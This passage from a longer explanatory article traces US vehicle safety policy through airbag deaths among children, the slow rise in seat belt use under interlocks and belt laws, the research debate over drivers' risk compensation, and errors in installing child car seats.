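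NHTSA confirmed the first death caused by a frontal airbag in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. Its investigators eventually confirmed 290 such deaths from the years up to 2003: 93 drivers, 184 child passengers and 13 adult passengers. Three-quarters of the drivers were women, who tended to sit close to the wheel. Most of the children wore no belt or wore it wrongly, and braking just before the crash had often thrown them forward. Another 29 children were in rear-facing seats, which put a baby's head beside the bag. The crashes were minor to moderate, and many of the victims would probably have survived without an airbag.

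The response was a public campaign and a change in the rules. In January 1996 NHTSA and two partner organisations brought together more than 180 safety professionals, and companies and other members pledged almost $10 million to persuade parents to put children in the back seat. The share of parents who thought it safe for a child of eight or under to ride in front of an airbag fell from 78% in 1996 to 18% by 2002. NHTSA also changed its rules so that manufacturers could fit less powerful bags, which they began to do in 1998 models. Hollowell, who worked at the agency, describes the longer-term fix, a rule of 12 May 2000 requiring "advanced" airbags. These use sensors to inflate less forcefully, or not at all, when a small person or a child seat is in front of them, and manufacturers must test them with dummies of different sizes. All new passenger vehicles had to have them by the 2007 model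 year.

NHTSA confirmed two such deaths in 2007 and one in 2008. Nearly 90% of all the deaths were in vehicles made before 1998, which suggests that the redesign worked, although older vehicles had also been on the road longer. But many of those older vehicles were still in use in 2008, when there were hardly any such deaths, so much of the decline must have come from parents moving their children to the back seat.

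### Did the delay prevent those deaths or postpone them?

Officials estimate that airbags had saved 28,244 lives in the United States by the start of 2009, while inflating bags had killed at least 320 people, or about one for every 88 saved. Most of the people saved were adults in severe crashes, while most of those killed were children in mild ones.

Mueller reports a later NHTSA estimate of 70,059 lives saved through 2019, including 4,330 in that year. This estimate probably uses a different method from the earlier one, because the total is too high to be a simple continuation. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) gives 2,790 for 2017, and eleven more years at that rate would bring the earlier total to only about 59,000. Both estimates are calculated from death rates, because lives saved can't be counted directly.

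By these two figures, airbags would have saved roughly 28,000 to 43,000 more lives, or ten years of full benefit, if they had spread through the fleet in the same way but ten years earlier. The true loss may well be greater, because airbags do more for people who don't wear belts, and there were many more of them in the 1980s. With more people unbelted, early airbags might also have killed more children. Even if they had killed ten times as many people as they did, the toll would have been about 3,200, roughly the number of lives airbags now save in a year.

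The delay mostly postponed the deaths that airbags caused. Manufacturers had seen the danger in tests in 1969, and it remained when airbags reached millions of cars in the 1990s. Waiting did little to remove it because hardly anyone sold airbags, so few engineers were working on them and investigators had few crashes to learn from. Once airbags had killed enough people for investigators to see the pattern, the first weaker bags arrived within about seven years.

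Adams cancelled Coleman's trial to get airbags into cars sooner, but the trial might have revealed the problem with fewer deaths. Two deaths among about 10,000 General Motors cars are far too few to give a reliable rate. Even so, if half of Coleman's 500,000 cars had carried airbags, and the airbags had killed people at only a tenth of that rate, about five people would have died, some of them probably children. Investigators examining every crash in the trial would have had a good chance of noticing why they died, more than a decade before NHTSA confirmed its first case.

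## Why were seat belts fitted long before most people wore them?

Seat belts became compulsory in new American cars thirty years before airbags did, and less than nine years after modern belts first appeared in a car. But a belt protects only people who fasten it, and another 48 years passed before observers found nine in ten front-seat occupants wearing one.

The modern three-point belt is a single strap that crosses the lap and chest and is fixed at three places. Volvo delivered the first car with three-point belts in front to a Swedish dealer on 13 August 1959, according to Carsales' *Buckled to the history of seatbelts*. US rules required belts in all new cars from 1 January 1968 but allowed separate lap and shoulder belts. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review requested by Congress, the regulator did not require the joined type until 1973, fourteen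 years after Volvo's delivery.

Few people used the belts they had. When researchers watched drivers of 1968 to 1971 models, they saw 9% to 16% wearing only the lap belt and 1% to 6% wearing both. The share of front-seat occupants wearing belts later changed as follows:

| Year | Observed use | Belt laws for adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 14% | None in any state |
| 1992 | 62% | 42 states and the District of Columbia |
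| 2002 | 75% | Every state except New Hampshire |
| 2012 | 86.1% | The same |
| 2016 | 90.1% | The same |
| 2024 | 91.2% | The same |
| 2025 | 91.3% | The same |

NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) describes the national survey behind the recent figures. In June 2025, observers at 1,624 roadside sites recorded 143,212 people and counted anyone with a shoulder belt across the body as belted. The 95% confidence interval for belt use runs from 89.2% to 93.0%, so the change since 2024 could easily be due to chance. The observers work only in daylight and start just after an annual police campaign on belts, which probably raises the result above the full-year average.

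A shortage of belts can't explain the 14% rate of belt use in 1983. Front lap belts had been standard since 1964, so a car without them was by then about twenty years old. Belt use had also been falling as older cars left the road. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported NHTSA surveys in the later 1970s that measured it at 25%, then 22%, then about 20%.

### Persuasion, buzzers and the interlock

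Officials first tried to increase belt use through advertisements in the late 1960s and early 1970s, which the Transportation Research Board judged largely ineffective on their own. Results were similar in Britain. According to *Paternalism in Historical Context*, a history of British helmet and belt laws, only 30% of drivers wore belts in the early 1970s, even after intensive advertising.

One likely reason is that drivers who ignored the advertisements and went without a belt almost always arrived unhurt. At the American death rate of 1966, a ten-mile trip carried about one chance in two million of a death. But any discomfort from wearing a belt came on every trip. In a national survey in 1978, people who seldom wore belts called them confining and bothersome, and many who never wore them thought belts were dangerous.

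NHTSA then tried to use the car itself to get people to wear belts. From January 1972, a manufacturer that did not install passive restraints had to install a light and a buzzer that ran for at least a minute if the car was in gear and someone in front was unbelted. Owners learned to silence the buzzer by knotting the belt or by buckling it and tucking it behind the seat. As a stopgap until airbags were ready, NHTSA required 1974 models to have an interlock meant to defeat both tricks. The engine would start only if the driver sat down before pulling out the belt.

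Researchers compared belt use in cars with and without these devices:

| Comparison | No device | Buzzer and light | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental cars (1973) | 23% | 49% and 51% | 56% |
| Drivers at 138 sites in six urban areas (1975) | 23% | 25% and 28% | 59% |
| Drivers in 19 cities (1976) | not measured | 28% | 67% |

The rental-car trial made the buzzer look far better than it was, because few people bother to disable a device in a car they will soon return. An earlier IIHS study had found that the buzzer had no significant effect in privately owned cars. The Transportation Research Board could find no other NHTSA-funded test of the interlock from before the rule, and the rental trial did not show a significant advantage over the buzzer. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

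The interlock worked much better than that trial had suggested. Some of its lead in the later surveys may have come from the joined belts in the 1974 models and from people's tendency to buckle up more in newer cars. But those factors alone can't explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points. The gap shrank as owners disconnected the device or found ways round it.

Many motorists hated the interlock, which stopped them from even idling the engine without a belt on. Congress banned the requirement in 1974, about a year after it took effect, and also barred NHTSA from requiring any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. NHTSA replaced the interlock with a chime and a light lasting four to eight seconds, a choice for which the Transportation Research Board could find no evidence. In a 1976 study of 818 modified rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the new chime wore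 lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. The study's 5,429 observations, spread across several systems, are enough to rule out a large effect but not a gain of two or three points.

The same study found a better design, a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, combined with a check that the driver had sat down first. Congress had not banned a persistent light, but NHTSA kept the short warning as its minimum for half a century. When campaigners petitioned for stronger reminders in 1998, the agency replied that it had no authority to require sounds longer than eight seconds. The backlash against the rushed interlock therefore deprived the regulator of both that device and a milder remedy that later proved effective.

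Manufacturers remained free to do more, and Ford did on some of its model-year 2000 vehicles. If the car was moving and the driver was still unbelted about 65 seconds after starting it, a chime and a flashing light came on for six seconds, stopped for thirty, and repeated for up to five minutes. A later experiment compared persistent reminders with interlocks among part-time belt users who had all recently been ticketed for not wearing a belt. The IIHS reports that sounds lasting 100 seconds or longer raised belt use by about a third, and an interlock that held the car to 15 miles an hour did no better.

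### Belt laws and police campaigns

New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear belts in 1984. Other states followed quickly, partly because Dole's airbag bargain gave car makers a reason to lobby for such laws. By 1992, these laws covered 93% of the population. Observed use rose by 48 percentage points in about eight years, after publicity and devices had produced no lasting gain in two decades.

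NHTSA estimated in 2002 that each additional percentage point of seat belt use saves about 250 lives a year. The first people to comply were probably safer drivers than those who held out, so early gains in use would have saved fewer lives per point. Even at half the estimate, the rise from 14% to 62% would save about 6,000 lives a year. By this reckoning, the delay did most of its harm in the sixteen years between the rule requiring belts in cars and the first state law requiring people to wear them.

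The laws probably don't explain all of the increase in belt use. Manufacturers were selling cars with automatic belts in the same period, and most surveys found that these also raised use. New Hampshire still has no belt law for adults, yet the National Safety Council puts its front-seat use at 78.2%, higher than the national figure in 2002, so some of the habit has clearly spread without compulsion. Use is 97.5% in California, where the police enforce the law strictly.

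Most early state laws were weak because they allowed only secondary enforcement, meaning police could ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence, such as an expired licence plate. Under primary enforcement, police may stop a car for a belt violation alone. Legislators in some states chose secondary enforcement because they feared that police would use a primary law to harass minorities. Several later studies found that minorities' share of tickets stayed the same or fell after a state switched to primary enforcement. By May 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had primary laws.

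In 2002 use was 80% in places with primary laws and 69% elsewhere. That gap overstates the effect of the law if states where people already accept belts are also more willing to pass strict laws. Comparing the same states before and after a change avoids much of this problem, and *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a medical review, cites a 2004 finding that use rose by 14% in states that switched to primary laws. By 2025 the gap between the two groups had narrowed to about three points, 91.9% against 88.7%. The effect on deaths is smaller and less certain. A 2001 review estimated that primary laws cut deaths by 3% to 14% more than secondary laws do, and more recent studies have found smaller effects.

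Higher fines also help. According to the IIHS, researchers found that raising a fine from $25 to $60 was associated with a rise in seat belt use of 3 to 4 percentage points, and raising it to $100 with a rise of 6 to 7. But there is little left to gain from stricter laws. In *Better Seat Belt Laws Would Calculate Safety & Saved Lives* (2026), the institute estimates that the best laws in every state would have saved 277 lives in 2023, less than 1% of road deaths.

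A law works better when drivers expect the police to enforce it. North Carolina began the first statewide "Click It or Ticket" campaign in 1993, combining heavy publicity with a burst of ticketing, an approach it borrowed from Canada. IIHS researchers measured driver belt use at 64% before the campaign and 80% after the first three weeks of enforcement. A before-and-after count in one state can't rule out every other cause, but few could change the habits of one driver in six within weeks. The effect fades, so most states now repeat the campaign every year.

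### Places that legislated sooner

The time between requiring belts in new cars and requiring people to wear them varied widely:

| Place | Belts required in new cars | Wearing required | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, Australia | January 1969 (front seats) | December 1970 | 2 years |
| New York | January 1968 (federal rule) | 1984 | 16 years |
| Great Britain | 1965 (front seats) | 1983 | 18 years |

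In the Australian state of Victoria, a parliamentary committee concluded in September 1969 that many people would never wear belts, however much education they received. It recommended making belt use compulsory, and the state's law took effect on 22 December 1970. Malawi may have had such a law earlier, but Victoria's was the first in a heavily motorised place. The other Australian states followed within 14 months.

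Victoria's law applied only to seats that already had a belt, so its effect depended on how many seats had belts and how many people wore them. *Compulsory Wearing of Seat Belts* (McLean, 1973) collected the early evaluations. Observers watched 63,587 cars in Melbourne in the year after the law and found three-point belts in 73% of them. Three-quarters of the drivers who had belts were wearing them, or about 55% of all drivers. In country areas, 64% of drivers with belts wore them. In September 1970, about 10% of all occupants in the state had worn belts, according to *Fatality Rates* (Gargett, Nguyen and Cosgrove, 2009).

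The effect on deaths was harder to establish. In July 1971 J. C. Lane warned in a medical journal against crediting the law too soon. Road deaths in Victoria had fallen from 442 to 380 in the first five months of the year, but in South Australia, which had no such law yet, they had fallen from 160 to 112. Victoria's road engineers responded by comparing car occupants, whom the law could help, with other road users. In the first half of 1971, casualties fell 18.2% among car occupants and 5.7% among the others. The engineers also showed that 1970 had been an unusually bad year in South Australia, so a fall there was likely anyway.

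McLean summarised the results from Victoria and New South Wales as a reduction of about 20% in occupant deaths. This is close to the fall of roughly 21% that would be expected if a belt cuts the risk of death by 45% and use rises from 10% to 55%. In rural Victoria, deaths fell by only 6%, which McLean linked to lower use and more violent crashes.

Later claims about the effect of seat belts in Victoria are exaggerated. Gargett and colleagues fitted an equation to forty years of data, which implies that raising belt use from zero to 95% would by itself cut the death rate by three-quarters, from about 43 to 11 per billion vehicle kilometres. Belts only about halve an occupant's risk and do not protect pedestrians, so this figure must include the effect of other improvements, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

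Making belts compulsory didn't quickly get everyone to wear them either. In Victoria, 95% of drivers had a belt by March 1976, but the share wearing one reached 95% only in 1989 for drivers and in 1993 for all occupants, 23 years after the law. An investigator examined 60 crash victims reported as belted and found reasonable evidence of a belt in only 36 cases. Five of the 60 had been in cars with no belts. People who did wear belts often wore them badly. The investigator could judge the adjustment in 16 cases, and the belt was too loose in 15 of them.

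In Britain the obstacle was political. After the government opened a formal consultation in 1973, Parliament treated compulsion as a question of personal morality and gave members a free vote, as it did on abortion. Supporters tried ten times to pass a law between 1973 and 1981, under governments of both parties, while most of Britain's European neighbours passed theirs. Americans were also wary of compulsion. In the 1978 survey, they preferred automatic protection by two to one over any measure that forced them to buckle up.

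### Who is still unbelted?

Rear-seat passengers wear seat belts less often than people in front. In 2023, 80% of them wore belts, according to the IIHS. Only 34 states and the District of Columbia require adults in the back seat to buckle up, and many adults believe the back seat is safe enough without a belt. In a frontal crash, a belted driver's risk of death is 137% higher if the passenger behind is unbelted rather than belted.

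Only half of the people aged 13 and over who died in passenger vehicles in 2023 were wearing belts. If 91% of people wear belts and a belt halves the risk of death, unbelted people should make up about one in six of the dead. To make up half, they must be in deadly crashes about five times as often as belted people, partly because people who don't wear belts tend to be riskier drivers. This also explains why the unbelted share of deaths doesn't always fall much when belt use rises. Between 2012 and 2024, observed use rose from 86.1% to 91.2%, but the unbelted share of daytime front-seat deaths fell only from 41.0% to 39.7%.

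A stronger reminder might reach some of these people. In 2012 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to start work on a rule requiring reminders for rear seats. GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, lists a first notice in September 2019, a proposal in September 2023 and a final rule on 3 January 2025.

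The rule requires cars to show the driver at the start of a trip how many rear belts, or which ones, are fastened or unfastened, and to give a sound and a light if somebody undoes one on the way. For the front seats, a light must stay on until the occupant buckles up. A sound must also play for at least 30 seconds at the start, unless the occupant buckles up or the car reaches 10 kilometres an hour first. At or above that speed, a sound must continue until the occupant buckles up. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) estimates that the rule will save 22 lives a year in front seats and 26 to 39 in rear seats. The front-seat estimate is small partly because about 93% of 2022 models already had a front-seat sound lasting at least 90 seconds. Only 47% had any rear reminder.

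Manufacturers originally had until September 2026 for the front seats and September 2027 for the rear. They asked for more time, saying that they normally need 24 to 36 months to test new software on a single model and that the rule gave them 15 months to test every model. Safety groups had argued that one year was enough for the rear reminders. In a notice of the same name dated 6 April 2026, NHTSA sided with the manufacturers and moved both dates to 1 September 2028, sixteen years after Congress gave its order. Companies that build vehicles in several stages have another year.

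The agency wrote that it could not quantify the effects of the postponement. Based on its earlier estimates, a rough upper limit is 70 to 83 additional deaths from two more years without the front requirement and one more without the rear. This assumes that no manufacturer complies early, and some probably will.

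## Do people cancel out safety measures by taking more risks?

NHTSA assumes, in estimating how many lives new belt reminders will save, that people who start buckling up will otherwise drive as they did before. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers change their behaviour when cars become safer. In his model, a driver trades safety against other things he wants, mainly speed. A belt or a padded dashboard makes a crash less likely to kill him, so driving fast becomes less dangerous for him and he drives faster.

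Researchers call this risk compensation. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces the economic version to work by Lester Lave and W. E. Weber in 1970, but psychologists had the idea much earlier. In the 1930s James Gibson, whose view of injury Haddon later borrowed, wrote with a colleague that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because drivers would learn how quickly the car could now stop and leave themselves the same relative margin as before.

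Peltzman estimated how many people would have died on the roads without the federal standards of the 1960s and compared that number with the actual deaths. He found almost no difference, although engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the new devices. Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, and there were more non-fatal crashes. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the finding in which he had most confidence, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a version of the study for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Peltzman more cautiously called the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

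The argument comes down to one number. Let E be the share of deaths that a measure would prevent if nobody changed their behaviour, and let b be the share of that benefit lost to riskier behaviour. The net benefit is then:

N = E × (1 − b)

If deaths would be 20% higher without the devices, E is about 17%. If drivers offset a quarter of the benefit by taking more risks, b is 0.25 and deaths still fall by 12.5%. Peltzman's result puts b at about 1, so N is about zero. If b is above 1, the measure causes more deaths than it prevents, and if b is negative, it makes people more careful.

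### A fixed level of risk?

The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that a population is willing to accept. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's (2011) account of the theory, people choose this target by weighing the benefits of risky and safe behaviour. If a device makes driving safer, they take more risks until they are back at the target, much as a thermostat brings a room back to its set temperature. In the formula, b is always 1 unless something changes the target.

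Part of Wilde's evidence in *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety* was that road deaths per head rose and fell with economic conditions in seven countries. More driving in good times may explain part of this, but not all, because American deaths per mile followed the same pattern. People may also hurry in a boom because their time is worth more. This is good evidence that risk-taking responds to incentives, but we can learn little from it about whether people undo the effect of a seat belt.

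Road deaths per head in the United States fell by more than half between 1966 and 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed target level of risk. Wilde could answer that Americans' target fell too, but then his theory fits any change in the death rate, unless somebody can measure the target separately. Hoyes and colleagues argue in *Risk homeostasis theory* that accident statistics can show what happened after a road or car became safer, but not whether people have a target at all. In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, a reply from the IIHS, O'Neill and Williams flatly denied Wilde's claim that road-safety research had validated his theory.

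In 1949, the British road researcher R. J. Smeed expected drivers to use up some of the benefit of a better road, but saw no reason why they should always use up exactly all of it.

### Testing the argument on pedestrians

Drivers who speed up because they are wearing seat belts endanger pedestrians and cyclists, whom the belts don't protect. Deaths in these groups should therefore rise if belts make people drive worse, and otherwise stay the same. Much of the research relies on this comparison.

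In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Leon Robertson (1977), a researcher at the IIHS, objected that Peltzman had combined different kinds of death and used poor proxies for some variables. When Robertson separated cars from motorcycles and dropped the proxies, he found with the same model that regulation had reduced deaths. Federal standards for steering columns and dashboards don't protect motorcyclists, so an increase in their deaths may reflect only an increase in motorcycling.

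For *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), Robertson used a different kind of data, covering 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978. Cars built to the federal standards had far fewer occupant deaths per mile, and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. He estimated about 37,000 fewer deaths in total. The weakness is that by 1975 every car built before the standards was at least seven years old. Robertson adjusted for age, but he could not compare new cars that met the standards with new cars that did not.

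Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, used national time series like Peltzman's and found some compensation, but the engineering benefit "swamped" it. Studies of this kind cover one country over one sequence of years, so the effects of the oil crisis, a lower speed limit or a change in the age of drivers can be mistaken for effects of the standards. The result depends on which of these factors the researcher controls for.

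State belt laws offered a better test because the states passed them in different years. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used belt use and deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, so simply comparing belt use with deaths is misleading. That comparison did show more deaths among people outside cars where belt use was higher, as Peltzman would predict, but the link disappeared once Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time. They then counted only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced, since the timing of the laws depended more on politics than on recent deaths.

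By that method, each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year, and the effect on people outside cars was too small to distinguish from zero. Taken at face value, though, Cohen and Einav's main estimate implies that extra deaths outside cars cancelled about an eighth of the saving inside them, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval implies roughly two-fifths. The study therefore rules out Peltzman's complete offset but not a moderate one. One version of the analysis also linked strict laws to about 8% more deaths outside cars, but Cohen and Einav could not explain this result, and it vanished when they changed the form of the equation.

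Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added 22 years of data, during which 21 states tightened their laws. Laws with primary enforcement cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, and the main estimates again showed no effect on people outside cars. But in a check that gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates linked the switch to a stricter law with more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which is the best surviving evidence for risk compensation in the American data.

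An Italian study supports the same conclusion, for a different reason. Italy introduced a licence with penalty points, which drivers lose for each offence. Benedettini and Nicita (2011) found that crashes fell, but that drivers complied mostly by wearing belts, which led to more deaths outside cars. They argue that a driver with a limited number of points saves them for the offences he values most, so he wears a belt, which takes little effort, and keeps his points for speeding. This is a concern for lawmakers, but it comes from the points system and would not follow from a belt law alone.

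### Watching drivers directly

Researchers have also tested whether people drive differently with a belt on. Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, reviewed this work in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991). Drivers on a test track did not consistently change their speed when they switched between wearing a belt and not wearing one. Field studies found that people who began wearing belts because a law required it drove like people who didn't wear them. Evans concluded that drivers lose at most about a tenth of a belt's benefit by driving less carefully, and may even drive more carefully, perhaps because fastening the belt reminds them that they could crash.

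Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, reject evidence from closed-track experiments because drivers there face no real danger or consequences, and so have no reason to make the trade that Peltzman described. They also reject studies based on police crash reports, because those reports leave out every trip on which a careful driver avoided a crash. They accept that comparisons between whole states can give credible answers, though only to narrow questions.

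Their objection to crash reports is right about total effects, but it does less to weaken the estimate that a belt cuts a car occupant's risk of death by about 45%. That figure measures how well a belt protects somebody once a crash has happened, which is E in the formula. Researchers need other data to find b. Closed tracks can detect compensation, because in one experiment drivers compensated by a large amount for a change they could feel.

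### Where compensation is real but partial

Evans collected several cases in which people used up part of a safety benefit, and one in which they lost more than all of it:

| Change | How researchers tested it | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Studded tyres in Sweden | Measured cars' speeds on a curve without the drivers knowing | Drove faster, but kept a larger margin against skidding than drivers on ordinary tyres |
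| Quicker acceleration | Asked the same drivers to pull across in front of an oncoming car, with the engine at full or reduced power | Accepted shorter gaps, which used up 0.37 of the 0.50 seconds of extra margin |
| Anti-lock brakes | Assigned Munich taxi drivers at random to cars with or without them | Had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no change in the total |
| Painted pedestrian crossings | Counted people hit at 400 painted and 400 unpainted crossings over five years | Were hit about twice as often per person crossing at the painted ones |

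The taxi trial is the most persuasive evidence, because random assignment means reckless drivers could not have chosen the better brakes. German insurers found more crashes among privately owned cars with anti-lock brakes, but the buyers had chosen those brakes. An engineer had forecast that the brakes would cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%. The taxis with anti-lock brakes seem to have had no fewer crashes overall but caused less harm, because the additional crashes were milder than those the brakes prevented. Taxi drivers spend all day learning what their brakes can do, so other motorists may compensate less. The evidence from crossings is weaker, because children and old people may prefer painted ones.

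Drivers notice improved brakes or a more powerful engine on every trip, and both let them do something they want to do, but they feel a seat belt's protection only in a crash. This is probably why they compensate a lot for better brakes and little or not at all for seat belts.

Racing drivers are paid to take risks, so they have the most to gain from driving faster in safer cars. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that safer cars left the number of casualties unchanged. In NASCAR, the American stock-car series, a compulsory head-and-neck restraint was worth having because it almost eliminated serious injuries, even though the number of crashes per race rose.

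Evidence on helmets is thinner. After one Nigerian state made motorcyclists wear them, deaths rose from 5 to 18 in two years, but the number of motorcycles rose by a third and better record-keeping may account for part of the increase. With bicycle helmets, drivers may be the ones who take more risk. The psychologist Ian Walker rode through two English cities with a distance sensor on his bicycle and found that drivers passed about 8.5 centimetres closer when he wore a helmet. He was the only rider, and a 2013 reanalysis of his data by other researchers found no link between the helmet and passes closer than a metre. A 2019 review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues found that most studies showed no increase in risk-taking among cyclists wearing helmets.

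Newer cars can steer and keep their distance while the driver supervises, and drivers compensate by paying less attention. In 2024 the IIHS reported on 29 people who drove a Volvo with such a system for a month. They were more likely to look at a phone or eat while the car was helping to steer than when they drove unaided. Another 14 people spent a month with a Tesla and learned to fit their distractions between its attention warnings. Both groups were small, and neither trial could measure crashes. Maheshri and Winston cite their own 2025 study as credible evidence that even low levels of automation reduce crashes and deaths. The insurers' figure of 13% fewer damage claims among cars with automatic emergency braking also reflects any change in how people drove in response, though people who buy such cars may differ from those who don't.

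### The last people to buckle up

When more people wear seat belts, deaths can fall by less than engineers expect even if nobody drives differently, because safer drivers tend to start wearing them first. Researchers call this selective recruitment.

Suppose 10 million drivers all go without seat belts. Each year the 8 million careful ones have 800 crashes that would kill an unbelted driver, and the 2 million reckless ones have 1,000. A belt would prevent half of these deaths, and wearing one doesn't change how anyone drives.

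| Drivers wearing belts | Use rate | Deaths | Fall in deaths | Fall expected from the use rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1,800 | – | – |
| 5 million careful | 50% | 1,550 | 14% | 25% |
| All 8 million careful | 80% | 1,400 | 22% | 40% |
| Everybody | 100% | 900 | 50% | 50% |

Although b is zero, an investigator who looked at the 50% row without knowing about the two groups would estimate it at 0.44 and conclude that drivers had cancelled out nearly half of the benefit by taking more risks. The last 2 million drivers to buckle up also account for more of the lives saved (500) than the first 8 million (400).

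Real drivers do differ in this way. According to the IIHS, people who drive unbelted at night have more traffic violations and arrests than belted drivers. This probably helps explain why Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the government expected. But when they checked whether each extra point of belt use saved more lives at higher levels of use, as in the example, they found no sign of it. Their data end in 1997, when about a third of front-seat occupants were still unbelted, so they could learn little about the drivers most resistant to wearing belts.

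Pedestrian deaths help separate the two explanations. Selective recruitment leaves them unchanged, because reckless drivers who refuse to buckle up don't become more dangerous to pedestrians when careful drivers comply.

### The argument against mandates

Peltzman's result reached the public quickly, when the dispute over airbags was at its height. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reported that a *Business Week* article in June 1975 had focused heavily on it, and the Liberty Fund, a foundation that promotes free markets, held a conference on it for forty professors. But Coleman gave public resistance as his reason for suspending the airbag requirement in 1976, and NHTSA gave detachable belts as its reason for rescinding the successor in 1981. It is hard to show that risk compensation delayed the American rule, though the idea gave opponents of regulation a respectable argument.

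In Britain the argument was directly relevant to whether seat belts should be compulsory. In 1981 John Adams, a geographer at University College London, compared road deaths in 18 countries and found that those with belt laws had done no better than those without. He argued that belted drivers were passing the danger on to pedestrians and cyclists. If so, a belt law was open to a moral objection as well as a statistical one, because pedestrians and cyclists had not agreed to take on drivers' risk.

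Adams's comparison could not support so strong a conclusion. Fuel prices, speed limits and traffic all changed a great deal in the 1970s, by different amounts in each country. Members of Parliament could also have looked at Victoria, where casualties fell in the first half of 1971 among people outside cars as well as occupants. After the British law took effect in 1983, the statisticians Andrew Harvey and James Durbin found a significant rise in deaths among people outside cars, as Cohen and Einav note. But that result comes from one law in one country at one date, and estimates from dozens of American laws mostly show no such rise. Opponents had good reason to ask for a count of pedestrian deaths after the law, but not to expect a rise large enough to cancel the law's benefit.

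The Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets, still presents Peltzman's finding as a lesson about regulation. Its 2023 account mentions the racing study and the tendency of drivers with anti-lock brakes to follow more closely, but leaves out the studies of belt laws that found little or no compensation. Peltzman is more modest in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview published by his business school at the University of Chicago, where he calls his seat-belt research "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He still thinks any regulation provokes some offsetting behaviour and says the dispute is about how much. He also calls it ridiculous that people took him to be against seat belts.

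## Why are so many child car seats still installed wrongly?

Using a safety device wrongly can reduce its benefit, even if nobody drives differently. This is a particular problem with child seats because they take more work to use than a seat belt, which an adult puts on in one movement. A parent has to choose a seat that suits the child's size, fix it tightly to the car, adjust the harness, and repeat this as the child grows. When NHTSA examined a national sample in 2011, 46% of seats had at least one error that could reduce their protection in a crash.

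The early stages went fairly quickly. Most of the first child seats only lifted a child high enough to see out or kept it from climbing about. Manufacturers began selling seats designed for crashes in the 1960s, and a federal standard followed in the early 1970s, at first without a crash test. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 213a; Child Restraint Systems* (2025) describes the later version, which puts a seat and a child-sized dummy on a sled that simulates a frontal collision and limits how far the dummy's head and knees may travel. Legislators were willing to require restraints for children sooner than for adults. Tennessee passed the first state law on child seats in the late 1970s, several years before New York's belt law, and every state had a child seat law by the mid-1980s.

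### How a seat protects a child

A rear-facing seat supports a baby's head and neck in a frontal crash. A forward-facing seat holds an older child with a harness, and a strap called a tether ties the top of the seat to the car so that it doesn't tip forward. A booster raises the child so that the car's belt, which is used instead of a harness, crosses the thighs and the middle of the shoulder.

All three work by making the child slow down with the car, and slack delays this. Suppose a car hits a wall at 30 miles an hour and its front crumples by 60 centimetres, slowing it at about 15 times gravity. A child in a loose harness keeps moving at the original speed until the slack runs out, and by then is moving forward relative to the car at √(2as), where a is the car's deceleration and s is the slack. Two inches of slack give about 9 miles an hour. If the seat can also slide three inches before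 its own straps tighten, the speed is about 14 miles an hour. The harness then has to stop the child more violently, and the child's head ends up closer to the seat in front.

A rear-facing seat should lean back by 30 to 45 degrees. If it is too upright, a newborn's head can drop forward and restrict breathing, and if it leans too far, the baby can slide up the seat in a crash. A lap belt across the stomach lets a child's hips slip underneath, so the belt presses on soft organs instead of bone.

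Most misused seats still give children some protection. NHTSA's *Child Passenger Safety State of Knowledge* (2026), a summary of American research, reports that seats reduce deaths by 71% among infants, 57% at ages 1 to 3 and 58% at ages 4 to 7. These estimates are for seats as people actually use them, errors included. In a 2002 survey, about 84% of infant seats had a serious error. Even if the other 16% had prevented every death, the misused seats would have had to prevent about 65% of deaths for the average to reach 71%. This assumes that errors were as common in fatal crashes as in the car parks where the survey took place. Some errors leave a child with almost no protection, but they are rarer. In 2011, 2% of children in forward-facing seats had no harness on, and 3% of those seats were not attached to the car.

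### Four surveys, four definitions

The figures for misuse seem to show a long improvement followed by a relapse:

| Period | Seats examined | What counted as misuse | Misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | Seats in a study for NHTSA | Any error | 79.5% |
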